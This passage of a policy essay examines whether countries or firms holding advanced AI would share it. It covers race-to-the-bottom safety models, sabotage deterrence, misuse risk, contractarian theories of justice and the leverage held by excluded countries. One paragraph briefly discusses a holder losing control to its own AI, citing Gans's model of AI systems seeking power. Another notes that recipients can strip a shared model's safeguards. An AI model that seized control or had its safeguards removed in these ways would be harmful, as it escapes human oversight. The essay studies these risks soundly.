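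This result may not apply to inequality between countries. Groups inside a country live under one government, which can tax them, exclude them from office or give their region's wealth to others. They may fight to control that government or to break away from it. Niger and the United States have no common government to fight over, and Niger's army could not reach the United States.

The studies of inequality and terrorism that led Kaya and Keba to reserve judgement produced conflicting results. Piazza (2006) found no significant link between terrorism and inequality, poverty or unemployment. Burgoon (2006) found fewer attacks where governments had more generous welfare policies, possibly because these reduce poverty and inequality.

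The findings about civil war are more relevant to what happens after AI reaches a country. If the government gives AI mainly to its own ethnic group, or if one region grows rich from it while the others stagnate, a transfer could increase inequality between groups in that country even as it reduces inequality between countries. A holder of advanced AI that wants to reduce conflict should care who inside the country gets access.

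### Do close races make AI less safe?

Countries and companies can also cause a disaster without fighting, by neglecting safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of this danger. Each team in the race has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

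Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, its rival can overtake it by taking more risks. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. That chance falls to 40% if the lead grows to 0.6, or to 60% if the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.5.

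In this model, sharing the proceeds of AI makes the race safer, but sharing the technology makes it more dangerous. A team that will get some of the money even if it loses has less to fear from a rival's victory, so enmity falls. Giving a rival the leader's technology narrows the lead, so the leader takes more risks. If a transfer halves both the lead and the enmity, the two effects cancel out.

Extra competitors also make the race more dangerous. The model assigns capabilities at random, so the best team leads the second-best by an average of a third of the range of possible capabilities when there are two teams, but only a sixth when there are five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates the case for openness as a way to prevent war, because a developer could learn that its rival is close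 behind from the same information that stops a government from misjudging its rival's strength.

The model assumes that added safety always slows a team down. That is sometimes false, since a company may need a reliable product to win customers. The model is also mainly about how careful the leader is, but a team that is far behind may be more reckless. Suppose such a team has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful and a 40% chance if it cuts corners, but half of its victories would then end in disaster. If it values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, cutting corners is the better choice for it whenever it values a safe victory by its rival at less than one third. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would be foolish to take the same gamble to raise its chance to 95%.

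The leader therefore becomes less careful when the race is close, and the trailing side can become less careful when it is far behind and dreads defeat. Participants in the 2026 race experiment behaved like that trailing side. Making defeat more bearable helps in both situations, as Roussel and colleagues' model also suggests. Helping the trailing side catch up is riskier, because the leader may become less careful even as the trailing side becomes less desperate.

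### Can states deter one another by threatening sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a different way to keep the peace in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

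This would avoid the commitment problem without anyone having to trust a promise. In the example of A and B, A would never finish the AI that would have made it so much stronger, so B would have no reason to start a war. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, which makes the threat fairly believable.

But the reasoning that makes the threat believable also gives countries a reason to attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that if only one country developed superintelligent AI, it would gain a decisive advantage over all others. No earlier treaty could then restrain it. Other countries could therefore have a self-interested reason to strike first, even if they would much prefer a share of the wealth from a country that could guarantee to leave them alone.

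Deterrence also requires each side to know when the other has crossed the line. The same essay notes that satellites can reveal a data centre's size, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the AI is, especially if developers keep their best models to themselves. A nervous government could therefore attack a harmless project or discover a dangerous one too late.

Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing as well. A country with well-protected nuclear missiles can still respond after an attack, so it doesn't need to act early. But a threat to stop an AI project is useless once the project has succeeded. Each side therefore has reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites or disable the other's means of sabotage first. Fearon compares situations where striking first brings a large advantage to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither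 can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. In such situations, there may be no peaceful arrangement that both sides would keep to.

The threat of sabotage might slow down the United States and China for a few years while they look for a better arrangement. It is unlikely to work permanently, because a damaged project can start again and algorithms may come to need fewer computers. It also protects only countries that can carry out the threat. Niger, unlike China, could not credibly threaten American data centres, so a balance between the strongest states would not give weaker ones access or security.

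### Does wider access make misuse more likely?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent any one state from dominating the others, but also to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by guarding the models and tracking advanced chips. Deterrence works best on governments that have something to lose, and much less well on a small group that wants to cause mass death and doesn't care what happens to its members. Accidents can't be deterred at all.

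The risk of a catastrophe can grow quickly with the number of parties that have dangerous systems. Suppose that each party has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through misuse, theft or an accident, and that these chances are independent. With two parties, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 2%. With 20 it is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The added risk can outweigh any benefit from a better balance of power, even if all 200 parties want peace.

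The figures are only an illustration. Real parties differ greatly, and a well-run laboratory in a small country may be safer than a careless one in a large country, so the number of parties is only a rough guide to the risk. Wider access may also help defenders limit the harm from each attack. A restriction does little good if the same ability is available elsewhere, as it was when the United States restricted Fable 5.

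The misuse objection is much stronger for some capabilities than for others. Cyberattack tools can also help defenders, but there may be no adequate defence against a new disease designed with the help of AI. A holder could share medical diagnosis, translation and teaching widely while refusing everyone help with designing pathogens. The objection therefore supports limiting particular capabilities for everyone, including the holder's own citizens, more than it supports limiting access by nationality.

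The form of sharing also matters. If a holder gives away a copy of its model, the recipient can remove the safeguards, and a thief can steal the model from the recipient. A holder worried about misuse will therefore prefer to offer money or a supervised service, but neither would do much to reassure a rival that fears being at the holder's mercy.

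## What is left of the self-interested case when holders neither need nor fear the rest?

Apart from a little generosity, a holder's reasons for sharing advanced AI have so far depended on *leverage*. A weaker party has leverage when a stronger one needs something from it or fears harm it could do. A rival that could bomb data centres has leverage, and so does an ally that makes machines for chip factories. Advanced AI could reduce both kinds of leverage by doing work the holder now pays foreigners to do and stopping attacks it now fears. Some philosophers hold that justice itself depends on leverage. If they are right, a country that lost its leverage would also lose its claim of justice.

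### Equality of power in Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need common rules because nobody is strong enough to be safe without them. He wrote in chapter 13 that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Since everyone is a threat to everyone else, even a peaceful person has reason to attack first. People escape this condition by giving up some freedom on the same terms as everyone else, under a government that can enforce the agreement.

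States have no common government over them. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but he thought this caused less misery than a war between individuals, because kings protect their subjects' work. A strong state is also harder to destroy than a strong man, who can be killed in his sleep. And Hobbes held that nothing is unjust where there is no common power. On his view, countries without advanced AI could warn a holder of what they might do to it, but they could not complain that it had wronged them.

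Hobbes also described a case in which his argument for making peace would fail. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he wrote that a man of "Power Irresistible" could have ruled everyone else as he saw fit, without their agreement. Hobbes thought only God has such power. A holder that could defeat all other countries combined would come close to it, and Hobbes's argument would give that holder no reason to share access.

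A century later, David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), asked what we would owe to rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and here the strong would suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that his earlier *Treatise* did not mention the power to make resentment felt as a condition of justice, which it tied only to moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

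Hume wrote that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them as towards animals, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. But on his theory, their mistake about justice was to think the Native Americans weaker than they were. If the Europeans had had a larger advantage in weapons, they could have been right that they owed Native Americans no justice, though it would still have been wrong to be cruel.

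Hume expected justice to spread as societies traded with one another for mutual convenience. By the same reasoning, it would shrink if AI let rich countries do without that trade. He also thought that justice would be useless if everyone had more than enough, just as nobody needs to own the air. Advanced AI might give the holders such abundance while other people remained poor. The poor would then still need rules about property, but the holders would gain little by accepting them.

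### From Rawls to Gauthier

Rawls adapted Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* and called them the circumstances of justice. These are that many people live in the same territory at the same time, resources are moderately scarce, and people have different aims. People are also similar enough in body and mind that no one can dominate the rest, and anyone's plans can fail if the others unite to block them. This last condition is *rough equality*, in which no party is so strong that it can safely ignore the others.

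But for Rawls, what justice requires does not depend on who is stronger. The people who choose principles behind his veil of ignorance don't know how strong they are, so they can't use threats to get better terms. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes Rawls's remark that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

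In Rawls's later work, people count as full and equal members of society if they are capable of a sense of justice and of forming their own idea of a good life. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a future AI system could pass this test even if it felt nothing. Their paper is about what humans and AI systems might owe one another, not what strong states owe weak ones. But the test doesn't depend on power, so people in a weak country pass it as easily as anyone else. Rawls applied it only within a single society, so it doesn't settle what one country owes another.

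In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier made the case without a veil of ignorance. He argued that rational people who know their own strengths, and take no interest in one another's welfare, would still accept moral limits because each gains from cooperation. Morals, he wrote, "arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". Peter Vallentyne explains, in a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, that Gauthier leaves animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations out of the agreement. They offer able adults nothing those adults can't get without them. A country would be in the same position if a holder could do without its labour and goodwill.

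Gauthier limits what the strong may do before bargaining begins. They may not improve their position by making someone else's worse, so a holder could keep its AI to itself but could not seize a neighbour's farmland for data centres. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson, 2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's objection to this rule, which is that people who accept rules only for mutual advantage have no reason to start from a position in which property rights already restrain them. The rule would protect weak countries, but it seems to need support from another theory of justice.

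*Mutual advantage* is the view that rules of justice are terms that each party does better by accepting than by refusing. Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, connects this view with the hope of giving justice a rational basis, and its great attraction is that even selfish people would have a reason to be just. But if the gap in power is large enough, justice no longer protects the weak. On this view, if the United States neither needed nor feared Niger, it would not wrong Niger by keeping all the benefits of AI. The difference between a claim of justice and a reason of self-interest would also largely disappear, because Niger would have a claim only while the United States had an interest in meeting it.

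### Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum

Brian Barry thought this result discredited the theory. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he pointed out that people normally think justice is especially important where power is very unequal. Mutual advantage makes justice irrelevant in those cases, so a conqueror could stop being unjust by becoming strong enough.

A defender can reply, as Hume did, that we must still treat the weak kindly. Robert Sugden, who discusses Vanderschraaf's theory in *Hume and Vanderschraaf*, holds a similar view. According to Eriksson, he thinks we have duties to help the vulnerable, but that these are not duties of justice. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the word matters because if a holder's help is only kindness, a poor country can ask for it but can't demand it as something owed. Its people are in much the same position as the slave with a kind master in Pettit's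 account of domination.

Allen Buchanan raised a different problem in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). What people can contribute depends on how others have organised the work. Eriksson gives the example of someone who can't walk, who is at a great disadvantage in a society full of stairs but not in one with plenty of ramps. On the mutual-advantage view, people who can climb stairs should pay for ramps only if they gain more from the extra workers than the ramps cost. Similarly, holders who build an economy around their own AI also decide which countries will have anything useful to sell. If only useful countries have claims, a holder could escape its obligations to other countries by making them useless to it.

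Nussbaum extended the criticism to poor nations in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Philosophers who imagine a contract among nations, as Rawls did, treat the parties as rough equals who all expect to gain. But the richest countries are so much stronger than the poorest that they have little to gain by treating them as equals. Such a contract must either ignore the difference in power or leave the poorest countries out. Nussbaum instead based the claims of justice of people in those countries on human dignity. She was writing about countries that were already weak, but advanced AI could leave much richer countries, such as France, in the same position.

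### How much would a self-interested holder give?

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints about mutual advantage: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. A single example of a selfish society that protects them would answer the first complaint. Van Schoelandt accepts that there is no guarantee, so defenders have to argue that a theory of justice doesn't need one. The answer to the third complaint depends on what a selfish holder would gain by helping.

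A self-interested holder will give an excluded country no more than the value of what that country supplies plus the expected harm that sharing averts. Suppose the supplies are worth 20 and that, without sharing, there is a 10% chance of a loss of 300. The expected loss is 30, so the holder will give at most 50. Now suppose advanced AI lets the holder make most of the supplies itself and prevent most attacks. The supplies are now worth only 2 and the chance of the loss falls to 1%, so the holder will give at most 5. If the excluded country still needs 40 in help, the holder has no selfish reason to provide most of it.

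| | Value of supplies | Chance of loss without sharing | Size of loss | Most the holder would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 20 | 10% | 300 | 50 |
| After advanced AI | 2 | 1% | 300 | 5 |
| After advanced AI, with more to lose | 2 | 1% | 4,800 | 50 |
| After advanced AI, with a greater threat | 2 | 10% | 300 | 32 |

Cheaper sharing could reverse the result. If AI cut the cost of the same help from 40 to 4, a holder willing to give 5 would still pay for all of it. If the cost fell only to 10, the holder would pay for half. Software may well become this cheap to share, since an extra copy of a medical model costs little. But the land, energy and chips that people also need could become more expensive to give away, because a holder with better AI could do more with them itself.

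The holder might also have more to lose. A 1% chance of losing 4,800 is an expected loss of 48, which raises the limit to 50 again. The possible loss would have to grow 16-fold, a small increase if the holder's resources grow 10,000-fold. But it would grow that much only if the danger grew with the economy. A new disease might still threaten everything a richer holder had, but an attack on one data centre would matter less to a holder with thousands of them.

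These figures are upper limits, and the holder might give much less. If it could remove the remaining 1% risk by spending 1 on better defences, it would have no reason to spend 3 on sharing instead. The limit also depends on the threat the excluded country poses, not on its need. If that country found a new way to threaten the holder and raised the chance of the loss to 10% again, the holder would give that country up to 32. A peaceful country with the same needs would get at most 5, so giving out of self-interest rewards the kind of threat advantage that Rawls rejected.

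### Predictions that AI will end rough equality

Bill Hibbard applied the idea of rough equality to AI in 2011, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*. He observed that people today have roughly the same intelligence, and that any English speaker can learn French. He expected AI and human enhancement to change this. If richer people can buy larger brains and use the extra intelligence to become richer still, small differences will keep growing. The most intelligent would eventually speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of decisions about society. Hibbard thought politics would probably help rich and powerful people combine their power with AI. He was writing mainly about individuals, but a country could pull ahead in the same way if it used AI to get rich and spent the money on computing power.

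Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, asked whether AI or population genetics might undermine philosophical ideas about equality. He pointed to a reading of Hobbes on which people are not equal but must treat one another as equals for the sake of peace. If that is right, proof that some people are far more capable than others would not by itself defeat Hobbes's argument.

A recent mathematical model of AI systems and humans, rather than strong and weak states, gives a result much like the threshold example. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when humans would stay as well off as they were before AI if the AI systems they dealt with did not care about them. In the model, the AI leaves humans at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their cooperation, plus the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. If those fractions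 are 20% and 10%, humans can keep at most 30% of all resources. If they fall to 2% and 1%, the limit is 3%, which may be less than humans need to live as well as before.

Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and the result depends on how much those people care about everyone else. A holder that needed nothing from other countries might leave them alone, but they could still end up poorer than before if it outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni compares this to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

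### Third parties who punish exploitation

*Strategic Justice* (Vanderschraaf, 2019) tried to show that selfish people could have reason to share even with those who can do nothing for them. It used a game that Eriksson describes in detail. Players meet repeatedly in pairs, and chance decides which role each one plays. A provider has a good and offers the other player a share of it. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both players. An inactive recipient has to take whatever the provider gives.

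A provider who offers an innocent player less than half becomes guilty. Others then give the guilty player nothing and reject their offers, so someone who cheats a helpless partner loses by it later, when dealing with people who can retaliate. The players are better off with this rule than with one that protects only active recipients, because each of them is sometimes helpless. Even a player who makes offers only to helpless partners gains from the rule, as long as that player is helpless more than about 29% of the time.

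Eriksson objects that the players could do better still by leaving out anyone who is always helpless, because fewer people would then share the same amount of good. She accepts that the right punishments can sustain almost any rule, but sees no reason for selfish people to set up punishments that protect those who will never repay them. The game therefore explains why selfish people would help those who are ill for a while, but not those with severe and permanent disabilities.

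Vanderschraaf's reply works for AI only if the gap leaves the holder dependent on some other countries, or is likely to reverse. Japan and France could refuse to deal with a holder that exploited Niger, but the holder would have to care about losing their cooperation, and they would have to accept the losses from punishing it. The risk of one day being helpless itself would give the holder a reason to share only if it thought this fairly likely. Eriksson's objection also applies easily to countries, since everyone can see which of them have no chips or data centres. Holders who expected those countries to stay weak could agree on rules that left them out.

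### Peace on equal terms

Hobbes had a further reason for treating weaker people as equals. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he argued that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must acknowledge everyone else as an equal even if nature has made them unequal. For the same reason, nobody should insist on keeping a right they would deny to others. He also thought that a man who clings to things he doesn't need, when others can't do without them, is to blame for the war that follows. By that standard, a holder that left computing power idle while hospitals in other countries lacked it could be to blame for a war over it.

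This argument assumes that the gap is small enough for the excluded to disturb the holder's peace. If they can't, the holder can have peace without treating anyone as an equal. But Hobbes thought that most people would rather risk their lives than let an insult go unavenged, so a weak country might fight even when it expected to lose. That would give a holder some reason not to humiliate others, though it might avoid doing so by offering courtesy and equal seats at conferences, without giving up any of the proceeds of AI.

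Hobbes came closer to the holder's situation in his reply to "the fool", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when doing so serves his interests, especially if it would put him beyond the power of other men. Hobbes answered that nobody can hope to survive without allies, and people who break their word can't count on having any. A traitor may succeed in seizing a kingdom, but he could not reasonably have expected to. This answer assumes that even the strongest party needs help and can't be sure of winning. A holder whose AI could defend it against everyone would not need help, although the holder might still be wrong about how safe it was.

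### Uncertainty about staying on top

A holder might lose control to its own AI. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak without losing anything. In his model, an AI that only wants to make paperclips would choose not to switch on a second AI designed to gain power, because the second one would keep everything for itself. The result depends on assuming that an AI can gain power only by creating another AI. The model also concerns AI systems, not states, and it rules out the alliances that make the weak dangerous in Hobbes's argument. A government that feared losing control to its AI would have reason to limit that AI, but not to share AI with other countries.

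The fear that another country will take the lead is a better reason to share, as it was in the insurance argument. But a holder that is ahead gains from sharing only if this makes the next leader more likely to share with it. Suppose the holder loses 10 units of benefit by sharing, has a 20% chance of being overtaken, and would gain 100 units from the new leader's help if that happened. Sharing then benefits the holder on average only if it raises the chance that the new leader would help by more than 50 percentage points.

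This argument therefore works only if the gap might reverse. If the holder sees a 5% chance of falling behind, giving up 10 units of benefit to share would not be worthwhile, even if sharing guaranteed later help worth 100, because the expected return would be at most 5.

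## What leverage do excluded countries still have?

No country is close yet to being both self-sufficient and safe from attack. In the threshold example, a self-interested holder of advanced AI gave less once AI had replaced its foreign suppliers and stopped most attacks. Neither had happened by late 2026. The United States still depends on other countries for the machines, memory and minerals behind its AI, and some of its rivals have nuclear weapons. But only a few countries have much of this leverage, and AI could erode some kinds much faster than others.

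### Chips

American companies design the most advanced AI chips but can't make them alone. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung control about 85% of the market for it. The American firm Micron has the rest.

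China's experience suggests that replacing such suppliers could take more than a decade. In 2015 it bought all its memory chips abroad. Ten years later its leading producer was still two to three years behind in ordinary memory and had yet to prove that it could mass-produce the fast kind. Foreign firms still sell about three quarters of the chip-making equipment that China buys. The United States makes much of this equipment itself, so it would start from a stronger position, but it would probably still need years. Advanced AI could speed up the research more easily than the construction and testing of factories.

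The allies would find this leverage hard to use. They rely on the United States for defence, and Washington can also pressure their companies. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced machines in Chinese factories. In an essay on middle powers, Forethought argues that allies should be willing to sell their chips to China if the United States denies them its best AI, but acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream politics. It also suggests that allies demand a way to disable American data centres, because a United States with superintelligent AI might no longer need their chips.

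### Minerals and energy

China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In October 2025 it announced that magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the plan within weeks. In exchange, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported, the United States suspended for one year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This is the clearest recent case of a supplier changing American policy by threatening to withhold supplies.

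A rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, so China will probably keep most of this leverage until at least 2030. AI might find new deposits or design magnets that need fewer rare earths, but someone would still have to dig the mines and build the refineries. China also has advanced AI of its own, though it is excluded from American models. Countries that only mine ore have less leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, but China refines most of it.

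China also has an advantage in electricity. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it could power 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than twice what the United States could. But Chinese chips use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so with those chips the same electricity would support only as much computing as roughly 110 gigawatts of American hardware. Other countries with spare power and money have some leverage too. American grids are short of capacity, so these countries can host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. New nuclear and geothermal plants could reduce the American need for such sites, but probably not before the 2030s.

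### Markets, data and talent

To make money from AI, companies have to combine it with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought argues that if several AI companies compete to supply the foreign owners of these assets, much of the gain could go to those owners. A government that stopped its AI companies from selling abroad would therefore give up a great deal of income and leave the customers to China. Rich countries and India have most of this leverage. A country with advanced AI couldn't replace those customers quickly today, but it would need them less if AI and robots let it expand production at home.

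Foreign users also generate data that developers can use to improve their models. This is weaker leverage, because developers have other sources of data, including problems whose answers a computer can check.

Researchers are another source of leverage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. But a government can't withhold researchers the way it withholds minerals, because researchers can move abroad. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that they are drawn to laboratories with plenty of computing power. Leading laboratories have also begun to use their own models to develop the next ones, so talent may be the first source of leverage that AI removes.

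### Weapons and votes

Nuclear weapons may be the most lasting source of leverage. A country with advanced AI might find another supplier if an excluded country cut off its exports, but it can only answer a nuclear threat by defending itself. Even if AI made submarines easier to find and missiles easier to intercept, its leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested defence. Forethought advises middle powers to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which Britain and France have and Japan and South Korea don't. But this leverage has narrow uses. France could deter an invasion with its missiles, but nobody would believe that it would start a nuclear war over access to an AI model.

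Leverage from cyberattacks is much less stable, because it depends on AI itself. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, has warned of "one-way transparency", in which the United States can find and exploit flaws in Chinese software while China can't see the flaws in American software. Goujon and colleagues expected China to match Mythos's abilities within months. A country without a comparable model would find it harder both to threaten a country that has one and to protect itself.

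Every member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so Niger's counts as much as Japan's. But most Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions. Countries may gain more influence by becoming trusted go-betweens. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that great powers can't reliably check one another's claims about AI, which lets technically capable countries mediate between them and certify what they do. Its examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. AI might make these claims easier to check, but a country with advanced AI can't be a neutral judge of its own claims.

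### Four scenarios for middle powers

How much leverage a country needs depends on what AI it can get without permission from those who control the most advanced systems. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, October 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, sets out four scenarios. They vary by the speed of AI progress and by the size of the gap, called the "frontier premium", that separates leading systems from cheaper ones such as open-source models.

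In "Chokepoint World", AI progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States can restrict its best systems and has reason to, so other countries keep access only if cutting them off would hurt the United States. Leverage matters most here, but rapid US progress could also make it disappear soonest.

The other scenarios' names suggest which combination of speed and gap each one describes. "Tiered Access" appears to describe slow progress with a large gap. A holder could still ration its best models, but suppliers would keep their leverage for longer and excluded countries would have time to develop substitutes. "Transform or Die" implies fast progress with cheap alternatives close behind, so the threat of a cut-off would be weak. Countries would suffer mainly from adopting AI too slowly, which bargaining with a holder can't fix. They would need leverage least in "Adopt for Advantage",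 presumably the slow scenario with a small gap.

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a strong position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario. Few countries have one, and it is expensive to acquire. Countries can also pool resources. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow interviewed by Tom Reed, estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some choice.

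### How far behind are downloadable models?

The best cheap alternatives are mostly Chinese models that anyone can download and run. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, every model that advanced the frontier between 2023 and mid-2026 came from the United States, and Chinese models followed three to fourteen months later. That delay matters little if progress is slow, but if progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in ability. The world could therefore move towards Chokepoint World even if Chinese developers never fall further behind in time.

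Many people use these models. In 2025, models from Chinese developers made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and those from American developers made up 31%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one person may download a model many times while another downloads it once for a whole company. The American firm Coinbase also nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending routine work to Chinese models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

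A country that has downloaded a Chinese model has less to fear from an American cut-off, but it still depends on China for the next model. Free models earn their developers little, and some Chinese companies have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users. Beijing may also become less willing to release models as they get more dangerous.

### Chip export rules

American rules on chips could make the alternatives worse. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence since 2023 to receive advanced chips wherever they are. But they could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues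 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

The controls on China are partial. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed sales there of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, under certain conditions. But Chinese developers describe a lack of computing power as their main handicap, so the November rule could slow them down. That would also hurt anyone relying on Chinese models as a fallback, including countries with no part in the dispute.

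The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in China. Singapore is subject to the requirement despite its growing influence as a go-between.

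### Could one country outgrow the rest without a war?

If one economy came to produce nearly everything, every other country would have less leverage. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the others, and describes the administration's efforts to achieve American dominance in AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether one country could pull so far ahead that it dominated the world without attacking anyone.

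Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more AI and robots, which produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. In Forethought's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they neither trade with nor copy each other. The larger bloc produces 86% of the total once it has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold.

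The United States produces only about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and could try to outgrow authoritarian countries as a group, in which case France might be among the winners.

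Foreign suppliers could slow down the leading country. If trade stopped suddenly, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, knows. But if the break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. If its economy were doubling every year, it would also soon recover, so control over chip-making machines would only delay it.

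Forethought considers copying a much stronger obstacle. Other countries can imitate inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also want to sell AI to foreign factories, which would use it to build robots outside the United States, and the US government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort, and it is unsure whether any country would make one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets.

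Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that captured most of the rest in space could keep its lead permanently, even after others had copied its technology.

Economic models differ on how likely any of this is. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up by imitation, and in others a small early lead grew into dominance. A leader could become dominant by building AI that improves itself, learning from wide use of its AI, or reinvesting its profits. The follower could do much more to prevent this while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so it shows what could happen under favourable conditions, not how likely it is.

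Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) got a much less dramatic result in *The Global Transition*. In their model, the United States produces 25.3% of world output in 2100, about the same share as today, and China produces 16.9%. This is true even with "transformative" AI, which increases the share of income going to owners of capital ten times as fast as in recent years. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth greatly. The possibility that a leader could outgrow them still matters to middle powers, because they might have little left to bargain with by the time they could be sure it was happening.

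### Countries with almost no leverage

Niger already has very little to bargain with. It makes no advanced chips, its market is small and it has no nuclear weapons. It exports uranium, but Kazakhstan and Canada mine far more. It also hosted an American drone base until 2024, when its military government made the troops leave, and the United States managed without the base.

AI may take away some of the leverage these countries still have. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that many poor countries have tried to develop by offering cheap labour. If machines can do the work for less, companies have a reason to move it back to their home countries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that every country without its own frontier AI could permanently lose economic and political influence, but Niger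 has much less influence to lose than France.

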